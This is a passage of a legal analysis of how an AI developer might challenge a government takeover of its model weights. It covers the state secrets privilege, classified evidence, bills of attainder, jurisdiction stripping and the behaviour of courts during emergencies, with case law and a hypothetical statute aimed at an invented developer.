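| Worst result for the company | Dismissal without a ruling on the seizure | A ruling based on claims it could not answer |

### The bomber crash behind the privilege

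The modern rules on withholding secret evidence come from the Supreme Court case *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, who then treated the government's negligence as proved. The Supreme Court reversed and set out the steps for validly claiming the state secrets privilege.

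The head of the department that controls the information must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. If the government seizes the company on a Friday evening, the company's lawyers should check who signed the claim and whether that person had time to read the material. The company cannot claim or waive the privilege itself, even for information about its own product. Courts have occasionally excused a missing formality. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) describes a 1979 case in which the inventor of a cryptographic device sued the government for patent infringement. The court denied him documents even though the director of the National Security Agency had only warned that disclosing them would be a crime.

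The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, which can include reading the evidence privately. But if officials can show the danger without it, the judge should not insist on seeing it. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege applies no matter how much the other side needs the evidence.

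If the claim succeeds, the court excludes the evidence and the case normally continues without it. The widows could still have questioned the three surviving crew members, as the Air Force had offered. They settled instead for 75% of the trial court's original award.

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, bought the declassified report from a website for $63. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*, the report showed that maintenance staff had not installed heat shields meant to prevent engine fires, and that the pilot had shut off the wrong engine. The report contained nothing about her father's project apart from a reference to removing secret equipment from the crash site.

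The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the judges. They lost in *Herring v. United States* (2005) because undoing a final judgment for fraud on the court requires proof of extreme misconduct. The Third Circuit thought the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as protecting information about the bomber itself, as well as the equipment on board. It also pointed out that the report named the electronics squadron and gave the mission's required altitude, and that nobody could now be sure what would have interested a Soviet spy.

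That is a reasonable argument for blacking out a few lines, but a weak one for withholding the whole report. The Supreme Court upheld the privilege claim without any judge having read the report. A developer should therefore ask the judge to read the disputed document, not just an official's description of it.

### When secrecy ends the whole case

Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a flight-planning company, alleging that it had helped the CIA fly them to secret prisons where they were tortured. The government intervened before Jeppesen had even answered the complaint. In 2010 the full appeals court ordered the case dismissed by six votes to five. The Ninth Circuit's *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* lists three situations in which a valid privilege claim ends a suit:

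1. The plaintiff cannot prove the basic elements of its claim without the secret evidence.
2. The secret evidence would have given the defendant a valid defence.
3. Secret and ordinary evidence are so entangled that any trial would risk exposing the secrets.

The majority dismissed the men's case because of this last risk. It also considered an older rule from *Totten v. United States* (1876), under which a court dismisses a suit at once if its very subject is secret. In *Totten*, a Civil War spy's estate sued for his unpaid salary. The majority thought this rule might bar some of the men's claims, but did not decide which ones because the privilege ended the whole case. The *Totten* rule would rarely apply to a takeover, because the seizure of a well-known company is unlikely to be secret.

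The claim that no statute authorises the seizure should also survive, because a judge can decide it mainly by reading the order and the statutes. The privilege is more likely to block claims about the danger or the government's motive. After Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark, their families sued the contractors responsible for the ship's antimissile system. The government blocked the suit by claiming the privilege, the Los Angeles Times reported. Officials could argue that a trial about what a frontier model can do in a cyberattack would be just as revealing.

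#### A defence the company cannot see

The greatest risk to the developer is that the government will claim to have a valid defence that it cannot disclose. In the example of the 12% investor, officials might withhold the intelligence report and still ask the judge to rule for them, arguing that the report would have shown a foreign interest in the weights.

Courts have not settled how much officials must prove to win by invoking the state secrets privilege. The main recent case is *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022), in which Muslims in southern California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A surveillance statute lets judges privately review whether certain surveillance was lawful, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that this procedure had replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Congress must use clear language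 to limit the privilege. For a developer, this probably means that the government does not have to use private review just because a statute allows it, and that officials could rely on some secret documents while withholding others.

The Supreme Court left open whether the suit should end. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit revived some of the claims, holding that the government could not win a dismissal merely because it "may" raise a defence that "could" expose secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Southern California Muslims Get Suit Over Surveillance Revived* (2024). The plaintiffs' *FBI v. Fazaga Brief in Opposition* (2025) says officials would have to show that the defence was valid, and the trial judge could examine it in private. The Department of Justice objected that this would upend every state secrets case in the Ninth Circuit, and told the Supreme Court that an informant had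 withdrawn the central allegation of religious targeting. The justices then threw out the Ninth Circuit's ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case*, but the suit continues.

A developer can no longer rely on that ruling in California, but Washington, D.C. has a similar rule. In *In re Sealed Case* (2007), the D.C. Circuit held that a secret defence ends a case only if it would succeed, not if it is just plausible. A judge applying that rule would have to read the report about the investor and decide whether it gave officials a defence under IEEPA.

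#### Secrets that everyone knows

Press coverage does not necessarily defeat the privilege. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, says the CIA held him in Poland in 2002 and 2003 and subjected him to brutal interrogation. He wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation. Journalists and others had long identified Poland as the location, but the United States had never confirmed it. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm it, because confirmation might damage the CIA's relationships with foreign intelligence services.

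The contractors were private citizens, but they had designed the interrogation programme and questioned Zubaydah themselves. The Court therefore treated their testimony as equivalent to confirmation by the CIA. Officials could make the same argument about a developer's engineers who helped the military use a model in a secret operation. The argument would be much weaker for engineers who only built and tested the model at the company.

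### The aircraft that left both sides where they stood

In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas (which Boeing later bought) to develop a stealth aircraft called the A-12 for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By the end of 1990 the work was almost two years late. The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, saying the companies had defaulted, and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion it had paid for work it never accepted.

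The companies sued, arguing that the government had caused the delay by failing to share what it already knew about building stealth aircraft. To prove this, they needed details of two other aircraft programmes that were among the government's most closely guarded secrets. Officials cleared ten members of the companies' legal team to see some of the material, and four of those to see the most sensitive parts. But at a deposition in 1993, a former Navy official revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers were authorised to know. Copies of the transcript circulated for a month before security officers noticed. After a second leak, the Air Force warned that even innocuous questions were too dangerous, and the trial judge stopped the inquiry.

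The lower courts eventually held that the companies could not use their defence but that the government could still enforce its claim. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that result in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that when secrets prevent a court from judging a plausible defence to a contract claim, neither side can get relief. The court must leave both parties where they stood on the day they filed suit.

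The government argued that the companies were already officially in default on that day. Scalia replied that "possession of funds and property" mattered, not the parties' legal position. The companies therefore kept the $1.35 billion but could not recover a further $1.2 billion that a trial judge had once awarded them. The Court called the result "rough, very rough, equity". The parties settled in 2014, when the companies agreed to give the Navy about $400 million in aircraft and credits.

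#### Why possession matters after a takeover

The A-12 companies benefited from this rule because they already had the money. After a takeover, officials would have the weights and the data centres. If a judge decided that secrets made the dispute impossible to resolve and left each side with what it held, the government would keep the company without having to show that the seizure was lawful.

The time of filing could therefore matter a great deal. A developer that sued at 8 p.m., before officials took anything, could say that it possessed the weights when it came to court, unlike one that handed them over and sued on Monday. But a court that declines to intervene may also decline to return property taken after the filing, so the company would still need a temporary restraining order to keep what it has.

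No court appears to have extended the decision to a seizure of private property, and courts have good reasons not to. Scalia relied on the courts' power to shape remedies for government contracts, and reasoned that both sides had accepted the risk of secrecy when they signed a contract for a secret aircraft. A company that officials seize has accepted no such risk. The Supreme Court also called this outcome "the option of last resort".

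The government would have a stronger argument if it claimed the weights under a classified Pentagon contract. The judge could still rule on any separate justification that did not involve secrets. If officials cited both the contract and the DPA, for example, the company could ask for a ruling on whether the DPA allows the government to take the weights.

The rule would favour the developer if it still held the weights and the government had to sue for them. Scalia thought it deeply unjust to enforce the government's claim when secrecy blocked the defence. The company would have even more protection in a criminal case, because prosecutors must generally drop charges if they withhold secret evidence that is essential to the defence. Disobeying an order to gain this advantage would still be unwise, because the company's executives would risk prison.

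### When only the judge sees the evidence

Officials who take control under a sanctions or foreign investment statute may prefer to rely on secret evidence. Since 2001, IEEPA has allowed the government to privately submit classified information to a reviewing court. Section 721 has a similar rule for foreign investment cases.

The leading sanctions cases involve Muslim charities. In December 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, saying it funded Hamas. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision, relying partly on classified evidence that the charity had not seen. The foundation had received notice and 31 days to respond when the Treasury reconsidered the decision, and the court thought this was enough.

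The owner did much better in *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009). In 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, during an investigation, and more than three years later it still had not reached a final decision. Judge James Carr held that officials had violated due process because they had not explained their case well enough for KindHearts to answer it. He also held that freezing the assets was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, for which the government needed probable cause and a warrant.

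In a later ruling, Carr told the government to declassify or summarise its secret evidence. If it could not, the charity's lawyers could obtain security clearances and read the evidence under a court order, without telling their client what it contained. The two sides settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a case about an Oregon charity, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the Treasury could use classified evidence without disclosing it. But the court held that officials should have offered an unclassified summary or access for a cleared lawyer, unless they had a good reason to refuse both. The Treasury had also told the charity only one of its three reasons for acting.

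Al Haramain still lost most of its due process claim because the judges, who had read the secret evidence, decided that nothing the charity might have said would have changed the result. This is hard to contest because an owner cannot explain how it would have rebutted evidence it has never seen. An AI developer should have a better reply if the evidence concerns its own model, since it can point to specific test settings or model versions that officials might have misunderstood, but it would have little to add about an informant's account of a foreign group.

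#### Routes without a rule on secret evidence

Title I of the DPA contains no similar provision for private review, and an order not based on a statute would have none either. The D.C. Circuit has said that courts should not normally decide a case on evidence that one side cannot see, although it later recognised that judges have an inherent power to read classified material privately. At the first hearing, the company should ask the judge to decide the statutory question before opening any secret file. If the order is unlawful regardless of the danger, the judge can decide that question without reading the file, though officials will still want to use it when arguing about the public interest.

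The Supreme Court took a similar approach in the 2025 TikTok case, basing its decision on the public record even though the government had submitted classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence in court raises obvious constitutional concerns. TikTok still lost, so keeping such evidence out does not guarantee that a challenger will win.

#### Making a summary or a clearance useful

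A summary can be too vague to answer. Compare two that officials might offer after the Friday-evening seizure:

- "Reliable reporting indicates that the model presents a serious cyber risk."
- "In a government test on March 3, version 4 of the model broke into a simulated power company network in six hours, without help from a person."

The company could do almost nothing with the first statement. With the second, its engineers could check whether version 4 was ever on sale, whether its safeguards were on, and whether they could reproduce the result. Officials could still conceal who ran the test and which software flaw the model exploited. In Washington, where *Ralls* entitles it only to the unclassified evidence, the company may have to persuade officials or the judge that the second statement's details are safe to release, while in California it can cite *Al Haramain*.

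A cleared lawyer could learn more, but one who cannot discuss a classified test report with the company's engineers may miss an important technical mistake in it. The developer should therefore also ask for clearance for an engineer or an outside expert. Some developers already have cleared staff because they do classified work, but the government controls those clearances, and courts are very reluctant to review its decisions about them. The government would also cite the A-12 leaks as evidence that clearing people does not remove the risk of disclosure.

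### If the developer's own tests become classified

An AI developer may have written much of the government's evidence, whereas a charity accused of funding terrorism may know nothing about the evidence in its case. The developer's staff may have tested whether the model can find software flaws, help with weapons or resist shutdown, and officials may have cited those results when ordering the takeover.

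The government cannot classify a private company's work just because it is dangerous. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Tests that a developer runs at its own expense would normally fall outside the order, but tests run for a government agency could be classified from the start. Separate statutes cover nuclear weapons information and some patent applications.

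A takeover could give officials control of the company's files. They might then classify earlier tests and forbid staff to discuss them. The company could argue that an unlawful seizure should not give officials the power to hide evidence that the seizure was unlawful. No court has ruled on that argument.

The Ninth Circuit said in *Jeppesen* that classification alone does not make information a state secret, so a judge would have to decide whether releasing the test results would cause harm. The government might reply with what Elsea and Liu call the "mosaic" theory, that harmless details can reveal a secret when combined. A list of the model's test scores, for example, might suggest which defences the government had failed to build.

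The company could not easily avoid the privilege by asking employees to testify from memory. Officials had accidentally given Al Haramain's lawyers a document about surveillance, and in 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that it was privileged and that people who had read it could not describe its contents in court. An engineer would be describing the company's own work rather than a government document, which should help the company, but a judge who thought the test results were dangerous might still exclude the testimony.

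The company's request should depend on whether officials withhold the tests of its model or rely on them. Suppose the company found that the model could not break into a protected network, but officials say it can. If officials withhold all the tests as privileged, the company should argue that they cannot cite the results in their own statements. If they show the judge only the tests that support them, the company should ask to give the judge its full results, including the settings and failed attempts. Otherwise, the judge might mistake one success in 500 attempts for a reliable ability.

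A developer can prepare for a state secrets claim before any dispute by keeping its own tests separate from work for government agencies, recording who paid for each test, and leaving copies of the unclassified results with outside lawyers. On the night of a seizure, those lawyers could file the results under seal with a sworn explanation from the engineer who ran the tests. Officials might still ask the judge to exclude the results, but the judge would know they existed.

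## Laws that name the company or close the courts

If Congress passed an act taking over a developer by name, the company would lose many of the arguments it could use against officials. It could no longer argue that no statute authorised the takeover, and it could not challenge the act under the APA, which covers agencies but not Congress. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the TikTok law in December 2024, it said that Congress does not have to compile a record of its reasons as an agency would. The company's most distinctive claim would be that the act is a bill of attainder. A judge could decide that claim mainly from the act's text and the public debates, so secret evidence would matter less. But Congress might also add clauses that restrict which claims a judge can hear.

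### What makes a law a bill of attainder

In England, a bill of attainder was an act of Parliament that sentenced a named person to death without a trial. Similar acts imposed lesser penalties, such as prison, banishment or loss of property. The US Constitution forbids both kinds. A challenger must show that the law singles out a person or an easily identified group, and that it punishes them without a trial.

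Singling out is usually easy to prove, but it does not by itself invalidate a law. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made assets of Iran's central bank available to the plaintiffs in one identified case. *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality* recounts that the Court called the assumption that laws must apply generally "flawed". Most attainder cases therefore depend on whether the law imposes punishment.

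The test for punishment comes from a case about seized papers, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After resigning in 1974, Richard Nixon made an agreement with the General Services Administration, the agency that then ran the national archives. It allowed for the destruction of some White House materials, including the automatic destruction of his tape recordings when he died. Congress responded with an act that ordered the agency to take custody of his papers and tapes. President Ford signed it on December 19, and Nixon sued the next day, according to FindLaw. The Court used three measures of punishment:

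1. **History:** whether the law imposes a traditional legislative punishment, such as death, imprisonment, banishment, punitive confiscation or a ban on working in a particular occupation.
2. **Function:** whether the law, given the type and severity of its burdens, can reasonably be said to serve a purpose other than punishment.
3. **Motive:** whether the legislative record shows that Congress intended to punish.

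Nixon lost on all three tests. The act provided for just compensation, so the Court did not regard it as a punitive confiscation. The act also had the legitimate purposes of preserving evidence for the Watergate prosecutions and keeping a historical record. The committee reports contained no condemnation of him. The Court called Nixon "a legitimate class of one" because only his materials were in danger; the papers of the presidents from Hoover to Johnson were already in presidential libraries.

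Justice John Paul Stevens was more troubled that the act named Nixon. He voted to uphold it only because Nixon, unlike every other president, had resigned and accepted a pardon. A developer could quote Stevens's concurrence, but no other justice joined it.

Compensation can also be slow. In Nixon's case, an appeals court did not rule until 1992 that he had owned the materials, and the government settled with his estate for $18 million in 2000.

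### Why three technology companies lost

Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok each challenged a security law that named it. The mildest of these laws, passed in 2017, barred federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and experts told Congress that Russia could exploit that access with or without the company's help.

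In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit treated the functional test as the most important of the three. The judges asked whether the burden was so excessive that the stated security purpose could not be the real one, not whether it was proportionate. Congress had removed Kaspersky's products only from the government's own systems, and everyone else could still buy them. The company suggested milder measures, such as an expiry date, but the judges thought each would either protect federal computers less well or make little difference to Kaspersky.

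Huawei faced a broader law, which also barred agencies from contracting with companies that used certain Huawei equipment. In *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States of America* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas rejected Huawei's claim because Congress had not held anything like a trial or found the company guilty of a particular past act. The judge compared the government to a customer taking its business elsewhere, a comparison borrowed from the Kaspersky case.

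That comparison did not fit TikTok, which stood to lose its entire US business unless its Chinese parent sold it. TikTok argued that this amounted to confiscation. The D.C. Circuit answered that the law required a sale, and that TikTok could return to the US market whenever it completed one. The judges also thought Congress was guarding against future harm, not punishing past conduct. Hostile remarks by a few legislators did not prove a motive to punish, because the test requires "unmistakable evidence". Steilen (2024) had argued in a supporting brief that the law was a bill of attainder when judged by colonial history. The Supreme Court considered only the First Amendment claim, so the appeals court's ruling on attainder still stands.

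A seized developer could distinguish all three cases, because none of those laws transferred a company's property to the government.

### When the claim succeeds

In 1943, Congressman Martin Dies accused 39 federal employees of subversive activity. A House committee questioned them in secret, and they could not bring lawyers or hear the other witnesses. The committee wrote its own definition of "subversive activity." Congress then barred any further pay for three of them, by name, unless the president reappointed them with the Senate's consent.

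In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law aimed at three government employees. Congress had written the law as a spending measure, but its purpose was to bar them permanently from government work because of what Congress thought of their political beliefs. The employees had lost their reputations and much of their ability to earn a living without a trial. The government's lawyers agreed with them that the law was unconstitutional, so Congress hired its own lawyer to defend it.

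A company, Consolidated Edison, also won a challenge to a state law in 2002. After a defective generator caused an outage at the company's nuclear plant, New York's legislature found that Consolidated Edison had failed to take reasonable care and barred it from charging customers for the resulting costs. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, struck down the law because the legislature had judged one past event and set the penalty itself.

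That court also held that the clause protects corporations, but the Supreme Court has not settled the point. The D.C. Circuit assumes without deciding that corporations are protected, and the government argued in the TikTok case that they are not. Even if the clause does protect corporations, a company has a harder case than a person. The D.C. Circuit reasoned in *Kaspersky* that reputation is a financial asset to a company, whereas a person branded as disloyal suffers in ways a company cannot.

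The clause would help a company only on the fourth route, not against an executive order. It appears in the part of the Constitution that limits Congress, and lower courts have generally refused to apply it to the executive. Congress might try to avoid the clause by authorising the president to choose which developer to take over. That would probably work if he had a real choice, but not if Congress defined the eligible developers so that only one company could qualify.

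### An act taking over one developer

Suppose that Congress passed this act after a serious cyberattack. The developer, Larkfield AI, is invented.

> 1. Congress finds that Larkfield AI recklessly failed to secure its latest model, which attackers used in May to shut down a regional power grid.
> 2. The Department of Energy shall take ownership of Larkfield's model weights and data centres.
> 3. Larkfield may claim just compensation in the Court of Federal Claims.
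> 4. Anyone who was a director of Larkfield in May is barred from working for an AI developer for ten years.

The act names Larkfield and there was no trial, so the case would depend on whether the act counts as punishment. Section 1 is the government's biggest mistake because, like the New York law, it blames the company for one past event. Congress could have said only that the model is dangerous and that the department can guard it better.

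Section 2 looks harder for the government to defend than any law in the three technology cases. Confiscation is on the historical list of punishments, and Larkfield cannot get its property back by selling to someone else or fixing its security. The company would argue that Congress could have imposed security rules, ordered a sale or taken temporary custody. It would also ask why the department needs the data centres if the danger comes from the weights.

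But section 3 would probably save section 2, because the promise of compensation in *Nixon* undercut "even a colorable contention" of punitive confiscation. The U.S. Supreme Court also cited an earlier decision about an act that transferred the property of eight railroads to a new corporation organised by the government. That decision is the nearest thing to a precedent for a takeover by statute, although it involved eight companies rather than one, and they were bankrupt.

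The act would not necessarily be punitive without section 3. In the railroad case, the justices held that the owners could still seek compensation under the Tucker Act, because Congress had not clearly withdrawn that right. Larkfield's claim would be much stronger if the act expressly barred compensation.

The government would argue that Larkfield is a class of one. That argument would be convincing if Larkfield's model were clearly the most dangerous when Congress acted. If two rivals already had models that could do the same thing, Larkfield could argue that only a wish to punish explains why Congress chose it. Congress could weaken Larkfield's argument by creating a process for dealing with other developers. The Nixon, Kaspersky and TikTok laws all included some broader provision of this kind.

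Section 4 is probably void. It bars a small group of identifiable people from their occupation because of something Congress says they did, much as in *Lovett*. The directors should sue in their own names, because the judge in Huawei's case refused to consider harm to employees who were not plaintiffs. Winning might not help the company, since a judge could strike out section 4 and leave the rest in force.

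Larkfield would therefore have a reasonable argument but would probably still lose its model weights. Most of its evidence of punishment comes from section 1, which a careful drafter would leave out.

### What Congress can do to the courts

Congress might also want to keep Larkfield out of court, and the Constitution gives it considerable power to do so. Congress created the lower federal courts and decides which cases they can hear, and it can make "exceptions" to the Supreme Court's power to hear appeals. Removing a class of cases from the courts is called jurisdiction stripping.

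The classic example is *Ex parte McCardle* (1869). William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, was in military custody after the Civil War and appealed to the Supreme Court under an 1867 act. Congress feared that the Court would use his case to strike down its programme for governing the South, so it repealed the right to appeal while the case was pending. The Court dismissed the case and said it could not inquire into Congress's motives.

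*McCardle* supports closing the courts less than it first appears to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Exceptions Clause and Congressional Control over Supreme Court Jurisdiction* (2024), the justices pointed out that prisoners could still bring cases to the Supreme Court under an older law. Later in 1869, in *Ex parte Yerger*, they agreed to hear a case from a prisoner who had used that law.

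The Court found a limit in *United States v. Klein* (1872). During the Civil War, the government had seized and sold cotton belonging to a man who supported the Confederacy. He later received a presidential pardon, which under the Court's earlier rulings entitled his estate to the money. Congress then told the courts to treat a pardon as proof of disloyalty and to dismiss any claim that depended on one. The justices refused because, according to Justia's *The Theory Reconsidered*, Congress had both interfered with the president's power to pardon and dictated how courts must decide pending cases.

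Courts have since read *Klein* narrowly. David Patchak sued over the government's decision to hold land near his Michigan home for a tribe that wanted to build a casino. The Supreme Court let his suit proceed in 2012, but two years later Congress ordered courts to dismiss any case about that land. In *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), the Court upheld the statute 6–3, but no opinion had a majority. Four justices said Congress may change the law but may not compel a result under the old law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Power over Court Decisions* (2024) explains. Two others thought Congress had simply restored the government's immunity from suit. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in dissent that Congress had picked the winner of a pending case.

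Under any of these opinions, Congress could not safely direct a judge to "find" that Larkfield had received fair payment. But *Patchak* suggests that Congress could get much the same result by removing the claim, unless another part of the Constitution protects it.

### Five clauses, from safest to weakest

| Clause in the takeover act | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only one named court may hear challenges | Valid | The Court upheld this in wartime |
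| No court may suspend the takeover while the case continues | Probably valid | The Court accepted it for price controls |
| The company may sue only for money | Valid for compensation claims, doubtful for others | Money may not remedy an unconstitutional act |
| No court may decide whether officials followed the act | Uncertain, but probably valid for ordinary errors | Congress set the limits and can usually decide who enforces them |
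| No court may hear constitutional claims | Probably void | The company would have no way to enforce its rights |

The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 let only a special Emergency Court of Appeals decide whether wartime price rules were valid, with review by the Supreme Court. In *Lockerty v. Phillips* (1943), meat wholesalers asked a New Jersey district court to block the rules. The Supreme Court held that Congress could send them to the special court instead. A takeover act could also limit challenges to one court, and existing exclusive-review clauses work in a similar way.

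The 1942 act also barred interim injunctions, so the special court could not suspend a price rule before its final decision. The justices avoided that issue in *Lockerty* but reached it a year later in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Albert Yakus and others had been convicted of selling beef above the maximum price. They had missed the 60-day deadline for contesting the rule, so they could not argue at trial that it was invalid. The Court upheld their convictions 6–3. It reasoned that Congress could make sellers obey a rule while they challenged it, because the alternative was wartime inflation.

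This clause could harm a developer most in practice, because a seizure of weights is hard to undo. The company could argue that a later ruling would be worthless and that the clause therefore denies it due process. No court has ruled on that argument, and *Yakus* favours the government, particularly if the act provides for payment and a quick decision.

If the act is otherwise valid, a clause that allows only money claims adds little to the ordinary rule that an owner who can get compensation cannot stop a taking. Congress could not set the amount itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Monongahela Navigation v. United States* (1893) that courts decide what compensation is just.

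The clause is harder to defend if the act is a bill of attainder, because the company would be entitled to keep its property. Still, a money claim can sometimes lead to a constitutional ruling, as it did in *Lovett*, where the employees sued for back pay in the Court of Claims.

#### Closing the courts to statutory claims

Suppose the act lets the Department of Energy keep Larkfield's weights but forbids it to share them with competitors. The act also bars any court from deciding whether officials followed its terms. Officials then give a copy of the weights to a competitor.

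The government would argue that Congress did not have to include the limit and can leave its enforcement to congressional committees. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA technician sued after the agency dismissed him because he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss anyone whenever he "shall deem" it advisable. The Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing the decision under the APA. The government would add that it cannot be sued without its consent, the reason two justices gave in *Patchak*.

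Larkfield would reply that its act, unlike the CIA statute, sets a clear limit. Officials who take or use property in a way Congress has forbidden act without legal authority, and the company could call that a due process violation. It would also ask the judge to read the clause narrowly, as courts often do. *Collins* confirmed that even the Recovery Act's strict ban on interference does not protect the housing agency when it exceeds its powers.

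The government probably has the better argument when officials make ordinary mistakes, such as sending a report to Congress late. Larkfield has the better argument when officials do something the act plainly forbids, though a clause written to cover that situation would give a judge less freedom to side with Larkfield.

#### Closing the courts to constitutional claims

The CIA technician also claimed that his dismissal violated the Constitution, and the Court let that part of his case continue. It said that barring every court from hearing such a claim would raise a "serious constitutional question", so it would not read a statute that way unless Congress had been clear. Judges still look for "the clearest evocation of congressional intent", a phrase the Congressional Research Service quotes. *Webster* therefore protects a company against a vague clause, but the Court did not decide what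 happens if Congress is perfectly clear.

The government's case for a clear clause starts with the constitutional text. Congress did not have to create lower federal courts, and the Constitution states no limit on its power to make exceptions to Supreme Court review. Herbert Wechsler, a leading scholar of the federal courts, saw no basis for exempting constitutional cases from that power. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in his *Webster* dissent that the Constitution does not guarantee a judicial remedy for every violation. Courts already turn away some constitutional claims, for example under the political question doctrine.

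Larkfield would answer that Congress's power over jurisdiction is subject to the rest of the Constitution, including the guarantee of due process. Henry Hart made that argument in a famous 1953 article, where he also argued that Congress may not destroy the Supreme Court's essential role. The U.S. Supreme Court had said something similar in *Lovett*, holding that the Constitution did not contemplate that a law stigmatising three named people "could never be challenged in court".

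The company would also cite *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). Congress had tried to stop foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay from asking federal courts to review their detention. The justices first read the law as not covering pending cases. Congress then passed a clearer law, and the Court struck it down. But that decision relied on a clause protecting prisoners' right to challenge their detention. Larkfield's executives could use that clause if officials locked them up, but the company could not use it to recover its servers.

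State courts would be a poor substitute even if the act left them open, because they have very little power to give orders to federal officials.

Larkfield should win this argument, although no decision settles it. Closing the courts would also strengthen its attainder claim. In *Nixon*, the justices treated the act's guarantee of quick access to a court as evidence that Congress did not mean to punish the former president. An act that named a company, took its property and closed every court to it would look much more like the laws the clause was written to prevent.

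Congress has rarely removed controversial issues from the courts. Members have introduced bills to do so since the 1950s, according to the advocacy group Fix the Court (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority Over the Federal Courts* reports that the House passed two in 2004, which would have limited the courts' power to hear cases about same-sex marriage and the Pledge of Allegiance, but neither became law.

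Epps and Trammell (2023) argue in *The false promise of jurisdiction stripping* that the tactic is unlikely to work in practice, whether or not it is legal. A takeover may be an exception because, while many laws depend on courts for enforcement, officials who already have the model weights can use them without a judge's help.

### A new law while the case is pending

Congress could also act after a developer has sued over an executive order. If the company were winning because no statute authorised the seizure, Congress could pass one that did. Judges must generally apply a new law to cases still on appeal if the law is clearly retroactive and otherwise constitutional.

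Congress did something like this for the Mountain Valley Pipeline in 2023. Environmental groups were challenging the project's permits in the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Virginia. Congress approved the permits by statute, barred courts from reviewing them, and sent any challenge to the statute itself to the D.C. Circuit. The Fourth Circuit halted construction anyway. The Supreme Court lifted the halt that July without giving reasons.

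A final judgment gives some protection, because Congress cannot order courts to reopen a case that has ended. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can change the future effect of an injunction. A developer could keep a final award of money, but if it had won an order forbidding officials to use its weights, Congress might pass a new act making that use lawful. The developer would then have to challenge the act.

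## Courts in emergencies and government compliance

Even if a developer has a winning argument, judges may be unwilling to rule against the government during a crisis, and officials may not obey a ruling against them. The Supreme Court announced some of its best-known limits on emergency power only after the emergency was over, and since 2025 judges have found the federal government violating their orders unusually often.

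### Rulings during an emergency and after it

In October 1864, during the Civil War, the army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer who opposed the war. A military commission sentenced him to death for conspiring against the government. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court freed him, holding that the army could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open. The war had ended a year earlier, and Justice David Davis admitted that "the temper of the times" had not allowed calm discussion of the question during the war. In 1864 the Court had declined to review the military conviction of Clement Vallandigham, an Ohio politician who had given a speech against the war, saying it had no power to hear an appeal from a military commission.

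In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court ruled for the government during World War II. Six of the nine justices upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, a US citizen who had stayed in California after the army ordered people of Japanese ancestry to leave the Pacific coast. In 1983 a federal judge vacated the conviction because government lawyers had withheld evidence that contradicted the army's account of the danger. In 2018, 74 years after the ruling, Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Hawaii* that *Korematsu* had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

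A narrower argument succeeded on the same day in 1944. Mitsuye Endo, another citizen, was in a detention camp even though officials conceded that she was loyal. The Court ordered her release because neither Congress nor the president had authorised officials to detain loyal citizens. The justices did not question the military danger, and the Court later took the same approach in *Youngstown*.

During the pandemic, courts became less deferential as the emergency went on. In May 2020 the Supreme Court refused, five to four, to lift California's limits on church attendance. That November it blocked New York's stricter limits by the same margin. Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ginsburg in between, which partly explains the different result.

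The federal ban on evictions shows that a measure can stay in force after a majority of the Court thinks it unlawful. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention imposed the ban in September 2020. In June 2021 the justices voted five to four to leave it in place. Justice Kavanaugh cast the deciding vote even though he thought the agency had exceeded its authority, because the ban was due to expire in a month. The agency then issued a new, somewhat narrower ban, which the Court ended by six votes to three on August 26 in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). The majority held that a 1944 law about measures such as fumigation and pest extermination did not let the agency ban evictions, however strong the public interest in fighting COVID-19. Landlords had by then waited almost a year, and if officials had instead seized a developer's model weights,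 they could have used them throughout that time.

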